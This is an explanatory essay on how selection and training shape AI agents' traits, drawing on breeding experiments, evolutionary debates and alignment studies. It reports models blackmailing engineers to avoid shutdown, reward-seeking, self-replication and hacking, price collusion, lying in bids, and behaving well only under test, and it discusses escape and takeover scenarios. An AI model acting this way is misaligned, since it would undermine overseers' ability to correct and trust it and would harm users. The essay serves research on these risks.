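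A model can pick up an unwanted habit even when the score correctly identifies good answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of any trait under selection:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(w · Δs)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and w is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term is the covariance between w and s, so the trait becomes more common if the answers that training makes more likely also tend to show it. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, and is zero for traits that depend only on the text. In a population of prompts, the second term corresponds to the changes that rewriting introduces.

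Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right and trained three models at each setting. When suggestions were right half the time, one of the three models followed nearly every wrong suggestion in a later test. Two of the three did so at both 75% and 90%, and none did at 10% or 25%. A model trained without suggestions answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so the others could have learned arithmetic and received more reward. Since models trained at the same setting developed different habits, a developer needs to test each one separately.

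*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a related change in a larger model, OpenAI's o3. It examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour, while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions tended more to favour the behaviour the grader would reward.

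### Toy tasks and missing costs

A sceptic could say that the token market proves little, because buyers who never check the answers they pay for should expect bad ones. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose arithmetic because they already knew that written working improves accuracy, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot. Giving the agents a calculator would probably have broken the link between the two traits. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait that nobody prices, even if no agent intends it, but not how often real markets leave such a trait unpriced.

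Pilgrim and colleagues reply that buyers often cannot check answers, or do not bother to, but can nearly always see what the tokens cost. This is plausible for a long legal summary, but less so for software that has to pass tests. The lack of a penalty for lying in the bidding and sales experiments is more realistic, since customers often have to rely on what a seller tells them, but these simulations end before a client can discover the lie, demand a refund or warn others.

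The studies used few models, which casts more doubt on their particular numbers than on the general idea. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and Tian used another, so nobody knows whether other models would produce the same drift in the neutral control or the same pricing. Ying and colleagues tested six bidders, but GPT-4o always played the client. Human judges agreed with its choices 96% of the time in a sample of 50 sessions, so the results probably don't depend on GPT-4o being unusually gullible.

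A more serious problem is that only one of the four main studies, the token market experiment, had a neutral control. Ying and colleagues could have asked agents to rewrite their instructions without telling them who had won. Tian could have had the shared advice revised without profit records, and El and Zou could have trained on messages picked at random. These controls would have shown how much behaviour changes through rewriting or training alone. So far, the evidence that selection itself produces an unwanted trait in language-model agents comes mostly from the token market experiment. Willis and colleagues provide related evidence for selfish strategies, but the users in their study chose between attitudes that the researchers had supplied.

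### Would pricing both traits solve the problem?

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, but they did not run one. Their final averages give an idea of what would happen. Suppose the only choices are a careful agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, and a terse one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. If tokens cost one unit each and a wrong answer costs F, their average costs per question are:

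careful agent: 443 + 0.06F

terse agent: 160 + 0.90F

The careful agent costs less than the terse one only if the fine for a mistake, F, is above about 337 units. A fine of 500 would therefore favour the careful agent, which would cost 473 units against the terse agent's 610. A fine of 200 would still favour the terse agent, at 340 units against 455. The payment for answering would also have to rise well above 100 units, or even the cheaper agent would go bankrupt.

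*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. Combining the two measures into one score with fixed weights usually found prompts in only a narrow part of the possible range. *CRAFT* instead kept a varied set of prompts, favouring those that no other prompt beat on both measures, and left the choice between them until the end. However, it counted only the length of the prompt, not the length of the answers, which the token market charged for.

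In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) selected prompts for both accuracy and low token cost, weighting tokens by their market price. They evolved prompts for three models on four tasks, including school mathematics and programming. The search produced a range of trade-offs, and its most accurate prompts remained competitive with those from methods that optimised accuracy alone. A developer who knows that brevity threatens accuracy can therefore select for both without losing much of either. Büssing and colleagues also mention an earlier method, *Survival of the Safest*, which did something similar for performance and security.

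The same approach can work when training weights. Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, but they did not test this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that changing the reward helps. The model's developers predicted how common a behaviour would become from how often the model already showed it and how much the reward favoured it. When they changed the reward, misbehaviour fell as predicted.

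All of these methods require someone to name the second trait and measure it. That is easy for accuracy in arithmetic, where a computer can check every answer, but harder for honesty in bidding. The auditor in Ying and colleagues' experiment could compare each claim with the bidder's true costs and abilities, but a real client doesn't have that information. The client could instead withhold payment when a contractor misses a deadline, which would penalise one kind of lie without anyone having to detect it in the bid. This would not penalise lies about qualities that the client can't judge even after delivery.

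## Do lessons from breeding carry over to AI agents?

In the experiments on beetles, hens and robots, a researcher decided which groups or individuals would reproduce. Researchers disagree about whether anyone will keep that kind of control over AI agents, and about how much it would help. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI systems, much as natural selection favours selfish animals. Two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replied in 2025 that developers choose AI systems as breeders choose dogs, and can therefore favour docile ones. In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher warned in the journal PNAS that breeding AI could go wrong even under human control.

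### Will competition favour selfish agents?

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, so selection can act on them. Companies and armies will adopt whatever beats their rivals, and Hendrycks expects this pressure to outweigh many developers' efforts at safety. He also holds that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, because animals evolve to help others only in limited circumstances. He does not expect those circumstances to hold between AI and humans.

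"Selfish" here describes an agent's behavior, and an agent can behave selfishly without wanting anything for itself. Suppose one company forbids its agent to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so other companies have a reason to copy it. Likewise, an agent that is hard for a firm to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

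In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but note that dogs meet them too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. On this view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody is choosing which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while humans control its reproduction, and feral once they lose that control. By this test today's AI is domesticated, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

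They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that controlled every copy of its AI weapons could still select them for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selfish ones could evolve and resist attempts to switch them off.

Boudry and Friederich argue that a market need not take the choice out of developers' hands, since aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, for example, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But air crashes are public, and the passengers who choose an airline are the ones at risk. When a company's pricing agent quietly colludes with a rival's, the company profits and its customers pay more, so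 market pressure favors the collusion.

An agent can also cause harm by being too eager to please. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI is likely to be submissive, because people select it for usefulness. It describes flattery as a greater danger, since flattery can confirm users' unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. People who select for flattery would then be harmed by the trait they reward.

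### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

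This is a claim about a correlated trait. If more capable agents also tend to be harder to control, selecting for capability will reduce control even if a developer approves every copy. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. The example is weak, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent may have access to its supervisors' computers. But the contrast with animals is also overstated, because dog breeders did select for obedience, which affects control directly, and AI developers can score obedience and ability together. Nobody in the exchange measures how capability and control are correlated.

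The biologists and Steels also object that no single breeder controls selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for engagement or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares this to medieval villages, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way.

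That holds when breeders want different things. But in Willis and colleagues' simulations, all the users copied higher earners, and in large groups most ended up with selfish assistants. People chose every assistant in that scenario, so the agents were domesticated by Boudry's definition, but no user could choose the outcome for the group.

In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it "phenotypically", by what it does and not by how it works inside, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Over a million tasks in use, the agent would make about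 100 such mistakes.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes most of this point but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. Breeders had an advantage, though, because a rare fault in one dog was limited to that dog, while an AI developer can release a million copies with the same fault at once.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, which would also require copies that differ and pass on their differences. If such systems did spread, imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the copies hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he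 mentions our ancestors as an exception, because they drove large animals to extinction.

The two sides disagree less about what to do. Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both what a model can do and how far the whole system around it can evolve.

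### What control over copying does not prevent

Keeping AI agents domesticated would not by itself prevent unintended strategies, though feral selection may be more dangerous. Such strategies evolved in two breeder scenarios. Wade chose the parents of every new colony in his selected lines, yet the beetles in the small lines became more cannibalistic. Individually selected robots evolved to hide the location of food, even though the Swiss researchers chose every robot that reproduced.

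Ofria's experiment in Avida bears on the argument over imperfect control. His test for fast replicators favoured those that slowed down only during the test, as Müller and colleagues' antibiotic example would predict. Ofria eventually closed the loopholes, which gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's doubt that deception could build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. But his success depended on a reliable measure of replication speed, and developers have no equally simple measure of honesty.

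Boudry gives another reason to doubt that selection will produce deceptive AI. In biology, deception evolves because it helps the deceiver's genes spread. He argues that a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is plausible for a chatbot whose conversations never influence later versions, but it doesn't hold when a developer copies the prompts of agents that win contracts, since an agent that wins by lying then leaves more copies.

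Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems that design their successors. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. Suppose two systems score 70 and 75 on real ability, and the weaker one persuades its judges to add 10 points. It wins by 80 to 75, even though the judges decide which system gets copied and want the abler one. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, which would remove those 10 points. This works for tasks such as arithmetic, but selecting for cooperation usually requires somebody's judgement. Objective criteria can also be exploited, as when GenProg deleted its answer files under a score that involved no human judgement.

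### With whom would selected agents cooperate?

Scoring whole groups can make their members treat one another better, but it gives them no reason to treat outsiders well. Hendrycks goes further and expects AI systems to side with one another against people. He notes that chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops. His argument uses three explanations of cooperation in nature, and each depends on how AI systems get copied.

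One is reciprocity. People can reward helpful AI today, but Hendrycks argues that once AI far surpasses them, they will have little to offer in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations in which AI reproduction depends on what humans give back. It finds that selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture hedges against risks that affect many systems at once. But if humans target their help too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment at all, so people must also be able to tell which systems deserve help.

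Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI systems favour their own kind, because they resemble one another much more than they resemble people. Resemblance alone does not have this effect. In Hamilton's rule, the benefit b is measured in extra offspring, so a tendency to help other AIs spreads only if the help leads to more copies of whatever causes that tendency. If a company copies agents according to how well their customers do, an agent that harms its customers to help other agents will be copied less.

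A poorly chosen score can reverse this. Suppose one copy of a model writes changes to a program, another copy reviews them, and the developer keeps the pair with the most approved changes. If ten out of 100 changes are faulty, a strict reviewer approves 90 and a lenient one approves all 100, so the developer ends up breeding lenient reviewers. Deducting points for faults found later can help, but the penalty must be large enough to make up for faults that are never found. If only one fault in ten is found, the penalty for each must exceed ten points for the strict pair to score higher. Using a different model as the reviewer would not solve the problem if the developer still selected the two as a pair, because leniency would still raise their shared score.

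Hendrycks's remaining explanation is group selection. He argues that mixed groups of humans and AI will lose to groups of AI alone unless the humans add something. This could also happen when a developer controls selection as a breeder does. A person who checks a team's decisions slows it down, so a developer who scores only speed will favour teams that consult people less. To avoid this, the developer would have to count the errors that people catch, or score the human members' results along with the agents'.

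The evidence so far shows indifference to outsiders more clearly than hostility. Tian's sellers kept prices high under a score that left out their customers. Muir's group-selected hens were no gentler with strangers than control hens were, though Muir had never selected for that. Kumar and colleagues' societies had no human members, so they cannot show whether agents selected for teamwork would favour other AI over people. A developer could test this by putting selected agents and agents from a neutral control into teams with people and with unfamiliar agents, then comparing how each kind of partner fares.

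### How AI agents differ from animals

A developer can make exact copies of an agent. This keeps selfish variants out of a team and lets the developer store the original and compare it with its descendants years later. But copies share their weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Farmers reduce a similar risk by sowing different varieties, so that one disease won't destroy the whole crop.

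Prompts are easier to read than genes. Researchers could see what selection had favoured in the token market by reading the evolved prompts, whereas Wade had to run further tests on his beetles. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the model's weights, which are much harder to interpret. Boudry and Friederich compare developers of such opaque systems to early plant breeders, whose crops sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active.

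Generations of agents can also be very short. Wade's nine rounds of 37 days took about 11 months, while a computer can run nine rounds of a short task in an afternoon. A developer can therefore repeat an experiment many times, which animal breeders could rarely do. But an exploit can spread through a population before anyone looks at it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Steels as calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

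Mutations in animals are random with respect to what the breeder wants, but a language model rewriting a prompt is more likely to make some changes than others. Boudry and Friederich see this directed variation as a reason to expect AI evolution to be less like natural selection. It can help the developer, because a model may make a useful change on its first attempt, but it can also work against the developer's goals, as GPT-4o's less generous rewrites did in the donor game.

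AI developers also borrow ideas from one another, which animals mostly can't do with genes. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. It could weaken group selection too, because teams that copy each other's prompts become more alike, which leaves the developer fewer differences to select on. Copying can spread a useful rule quickly, but it can also let a selfish rule into a cooperative team from outside, as migrants entered Goldsby and colleagues' groups.

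Finally, an agent may understand how its developer is testing it. Wade's beetles could not know that he would count them on day 37. Goldsby's digital organisms evolved to time their tasks to the tournaments, but only through selection over many generations, whereas a language model might work out the schedule from its instructions on the first day. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent would hide its selfishness, but they consider it circular to argue that testing will therefore create a wish to survive, because the agent would have to be selfish already. Their objection does not cover an agent that behaves well during tests simply because its developer has told it to score highly. To guard against this, the developer could base part of the score on ordinary jobs that the agent cannot distinguish from tests.

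## Is it better to train the cooperative behaviour directly?

Muir bred peaceful hens by scoring whole cages on survival and egg-laying, without recording who pecked whom. This favoured any trait that made hens better cage-mates. The alternative is to score the desired behaviour directly, as Danish researchers did with hens and as AI developers do when they train a language model to be honest or helpful.

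### Breeding hens on their pecking

Feather pecking is the main reason laying hens lose their plumage, and severe cases can end in cannibalism. In *Divergent selection on feather pecking behaviour in laying hens (Gallus gallus domesticus)*, Kjaer, Sørensen and Su (2001) filmed groups of about 20 tagged hens for three hours and recorded which hen gave each peck and which received it. They used these records to estimate each bird's inherited tendency to peck, then bred one line from the birds with the lowest estimates and another from those with the highest.

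| Third generation, per hen per hour | Low-pecking line | High-pecking line |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts of feather pecking | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| Single feather pecks | 2.51 | 13.9 |
| Bouts of aggressive pecking | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The sevenfold gap shows that breeders can select on pecking, but it overstates how much they reduced it. Pecking fell by about 0.3 bouts a generation in the low line and rose by about 1.0 in the high line, so roughly three quarters of the divergence came from hens pecking more. The researchers compared the two selected lines only with each other, not with an unselected line. They also filmed the founders at 68 weeks old and the third generation at about 27 weeks, so some of the fall in the low line may be due to age.

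Scoring the behaviour itself made the result fairly specific. Aggressive pecking, which looks different and was not selected on, stayed the same in both lines. But by the third generation the high-pecking hens were 64 grams heavier, and Su, Kjaer and Sørensen (2006), in *Divergent selection on feather pecking behavior in laying hens has caused differences*, report that the lines also differed in egg production, egg quality and feed efficiency. Selecting directly on a behaviour therefore does not prevent correlated traits from changing with it. *Genetic parameters and signatures of selection in two divergent laying hen lines* (Grams, Wellmann and colleagues, 2015) describes 11 generations of selection, in which the difference in pecking between the lines stayed constant from the second generation.

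*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives two reasons why breeders cannot rely on this method. The first is that watching hens takes too long. Kjaer and colleagues filmed 22 pens in each of the last two generations, which made 66 hours of tape, and analysed it at normal speed. Counting pecks also misses part of the inherited variation, because whether a hen dies from cannibalism depends partly on her own genes and partly on those of the hens that peck her. Muir's survival scores reflected both sets of genes.

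Software agents take less work to watch, because a second language model can read everything they write. But the victim's part in a conflict is still easy to miss. An agent that sends vague requests may provoke quarrels without being hostile itself, and a developer who scores only hostile acts would blame the agents that responded to it.

### How direct training works on a language model

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Direct training changes the model's weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

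The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Developers can also have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its predictions as rewards for the first. Or they can write the reward themselves, for instance by subtracting points whenever an agent breaks an agreement. With either kind of reward, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the agent might otherwise lose other abilities, such as writing coherent sentences.

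These methods can use much more information than group selection does. Suppose an agent sends 100 messages in a negotiation and one of them is a lie. A developer who can identify the lie can make that message less likely and leave the other 99 alone. Under group selection, the developer has only one score for the whole team, so they keep or discard everything its members do. Choosing the better of two teams gives the developer a single bit of information, however long the teams worked.

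That advantage disappears if nobody can score individual messages, because an agent rewarded only for its team's result faces the credit assignment problem again. Reinforcement learning also cannot reward an answer that the model never gives, although training on examples can introduce one.

Group selection can change things that training does not, such as which models belong to a team or which tools they have. It also works when a developer has no access to a model's weights.

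### Rewarding cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, directly trained Gemma2-2b-it, a very small model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs but not the game's name, and it called the moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game.

One version of the agent received its own points as its reward. Another received the sum of both players' points, which the researchers call a utilitarian reward.

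| What happens in a round | Reward for own points | Reward for joint points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| The agent cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 4 |
| The agent defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

A third version was rewarded according to a rule instead of the game's points. It lost 3 whenever it defected against a player that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise got zero. In the main experiments, the agents trained against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. Each training run had 1,000 episodes of five rounds, and the researchers repeated it five times for each reward.

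The agent rewarded with its own points learned to defect, which was a poor strategy even for maximising those points. Against tit-for-tat, a player soon earns 3 points a round by always cooperating but only 1 by always defecting. Training probably credited each reward mainly to the latest move and gave too little weight to the retaliation that followed. The agent with the joint reward learned to cooperate, and the agent with the rule almost stopped defecting against cooperators.

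Training could also partly undo selfishness. The researchers rewarded an agent for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards for another 500. The agent became more cooperative, and in later tests it played much like agents that had received the moral reward throughout.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other two-player games with different payoffs and new names for the moves. Agents trained on the rule almost always kept to it. Agents trained on joint points had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint total, since they cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where the players would have earned more in total if the agent had sometimes defected.

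This could happen because, as the table shows, cooperating in the training game adds 2 to the joint total whatever the other player does. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets the highest possible reward without comparing payoffs. An agent that cared about the total and one that cooperated out of fixed habit would get the same reward. Gemini showed a similar habit in Huynh and colleagues' game, where it contributed steadily.

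The habit also matters after training. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing against a defector, which earns 4. If users copy whichever agent earns most, as in Willis and colleagues' simulations, they will abandon the cooperator. The agent trained on the rule is less vulnerable to defectors, because in the tests it mostly defected against players that had just defected. Two rewards that both produced cooperation in training could therefore lead to very different results in a population.

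*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the agents learned a general principle. One of Tennant and colleagues' own checks supports this. When they kept the original names for the moves but swapped their meanings, the agents could not adjust, so some of what they had learned was tied to the words "action1" and "action2". When the researchers gave the agents unrelated prompts that asked for a choice between the same words, with no payoffs, the agents often chose in the pattern they had learned from the game.

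*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) pursues the same goal with examples instead of rewards. The researchers wrote down the preferences of a purely self-interested player and of a morally motivated one, calculated the best move for each in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained GPT-4o on those moves. This method needs little data, but somebody has to be able to calculate the right move. *MoralReason* also criticises both studies for training only the final choice and ignoring the reasoning behind it, which makes the agents' decisions harder to interpret.

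### How far does trained behaviour carry over?

The best evidence on whether reasons matter comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025 its researchers put models in invented dilemmas where a model could protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer about to shut it down. Models from several companies sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

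| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because most of the misbehaviour remained. The researchers had filtered about 10,000 training examples so that Claude never misbehaved in them, and the situations closely resembled the test. Examples in which Claude also explained why it wouldn't misbehave worked much better.

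The advice examples in the last row did as well as the best of the others with about 1/28 of the text. They look quite unlike the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only has to give a thoughtful answer. A model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader set of automated audits than models trained on the imitation dilemmas, which did not improve on those audits.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because the test score improves while behaviour elsewhere stays much the same. The developer then loses a way of detecting the problem without having solved it. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test in a similar way, by replicating slowly only where he measured them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas that imitated the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. However, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far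 more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic changed its methods.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its quantity. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In one experiment, training on a large enough set reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These gains survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models given identical training in good behaviour can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their principles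 they were trained on beforehand. Models can evidently learn different lessons from the same examples, much as agents given the joint reward in the prisoner's dilemma could have learned either concern for the total or plain cooperation.

In one of the invented dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that part of the good behaviour is tied to the Claude character and weakens when the model plays a different one. Developers often give agents in a team their own names and roles, so they should test the trained behaviour under those names.

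OpenAI has obtained a similar result with rewards. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), the company rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on several other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

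Such success is not yet routine. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads on these priorities at the same company as Kutasov and colleagues, and was writing seven months after them. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious methods generalized poorly. Together they suggest that a developer should expect narrow results unless tests show broader ones.

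Anthropic's dilemmas tested whether one AI would harm the people it worked for. None of them was a social dilemma among agents. An agent that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still keep its unit in a 64-player public goods game, where keeping it breaks no rule and no single player loses much.

### Rewards and tests are proxies too

Direct training aims at the cooperative behaviour itself, but it changes the weights through a reward or through examples someone chose, and either can produce a different behaviour. El and Zou trained models to write what audiences preferred, and in most cases the models then made more false claims.

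A model might also learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, as OpenAI's o3 increasingly did in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Trying to help and trying to score well usually lead to the same answer, so the researchers separated the two motives by using invented documents to set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that the training made the model favour its grader. Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, including how it was trained, so this does not refute the original finding, but it does show that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

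Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which features of training make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One of the paper's predictions is that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

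This complicates Kutasov and colleagues' advice to vary the training. When they added unneeded tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises, Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. The two findings could both be true, because variety removes habits that work only in one place and leaves whatever earns reward everywhere. Training will favour honesty if honesty earns reward in every environment, but if some of the graders can be fooled, it may favour working out what the grader rewards, since that earns reward in flawed and sound environments alike.

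Developers also select among models after training them, when they test several versions and build on the one with the best results. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this process. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value (how much good or harm it does) and a test value (how well it scores on an alignment test). Models with higher test scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but scores well. When both values follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is:

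1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the share of beliefs that score well on the test but are harmful depends on ρ, the correlation between true value and test value. It is 25% if ρ is 0, about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. With ρ at 0, selection raised the share to about 35%, because it removed low-scoring beliefs, and half of the high-scoring ones were harmful. Stricter selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed its final makeup.

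In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which was harmful but scored as well as the best. When this cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase is smaller than it looks because the 32% includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other two clusters, while the 10% does not. Eicher found that deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when the evaluator improved over time, the tests changed in response to the models, and mutation kept supplying new beliefs.

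These results come from a simulation in which beliefs have fixed scores, unlike the beliefs of real models. But the simulation isolates a problem that training alone does not remove. If a developer trains honesty directly and then releases whichever version scores highest on an honesty test, they also select for anything else that raises the score.

### Comparing the two methods

Neither Tennant and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues ran group selection alongside their training, and Kumar and colleagues evolved their constitutions without training a model. Any comparison therefore has to draw on results from different tasks and models. Even the hen experiments can't be compared directly, because Muir's birds lived in crowded cages with their relatives, while Kjaer's lived in roomier pens with birds from both lines.

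| | Direct training | Group selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must specify | Which acts or reasons are good | Which group results are good |
| What people can read | The examples and the reward, but not easily the changed weights | The evolved prompts, if agents inherit prompts |
| Main cost | Preparing good examples or a sound reward | Running many groups several times each |
| Likely failure | Good behaviour only in familiar situations | High scores by unwanted means |
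| People outside the group | Covered only if the examples or reward include them | Covered only if the score counts their losses |

Good behaviour is harder to specify in some tasks than in others. "Do not defect against a cooperator" is easy to apply in a game where the only moves are to cooperate or defect. In a software project, an agent that declines to review a colleague's work may be shirking or may have something more urgent to do. A developer can avoid having to judge which by scoring the team on whether the software works. Tennant and colleagues note that rewarding joint points has its own difficulty, because the developer needs to know what both players gained, while their rule needs only a record of the other player's last move.

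Group selection has the advantage that people can read what the agents inherit, provided that they inherit prompts and not changed weights. Developers can read what a trained model writes while it reasons, but Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability also makes reading prompts a weaker check on evolved agents, since a short prompt does not reveal everything the model does with it.

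The resources needed for direct training and group selection are hard to compare because direct training takes more human work and group selection takes more computing. Tennant and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for each training run. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried many versions before finding their best examples, which came to just 3 million tokens. Group selection with twenty teams of six agents, scored five times in each of 30 rounds, would require 18,000 agent runs, and a neutral control would double that.

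Both methods can harm outsiders, even when the reward looks moral. For example, if two shops each use an agent to set prices, cooperating could mean keeping the price high and defecting could mean undercutting the other shop. An agent rewarded for joint points would learn to keep prices high. So would an agent trained never to defect against a cooperator, because undercutting a shop that kept its price high would break the rule. Customers would pay more in both cases, as they did with Tian's sellers. Training on reasons might do better, since an agent that has learned why price-fixing is wrong could recognise it in a new setting, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

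Direct training looks like the better starting point when a developer can describe the behaviour they want and explain the reasons for it. It can correct particular acts, and it does not reward a team for reaching a good total by bad means unless the training reward itself does so. Group selection is more useful when nobody knows in advance what good teamwork looks like, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

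### Training first, with group scores as a check

A developer can train agents to cooperate and then run them in teams to see whether the teams do better. There is some support for training first: the Claude societies that went on to cooperate in Vallinder and Hughes's study were the more generous ones, and Celiktemel and colleagues' group selection kept prompts prosocial. Direct training could supply agents that are already cooperative.

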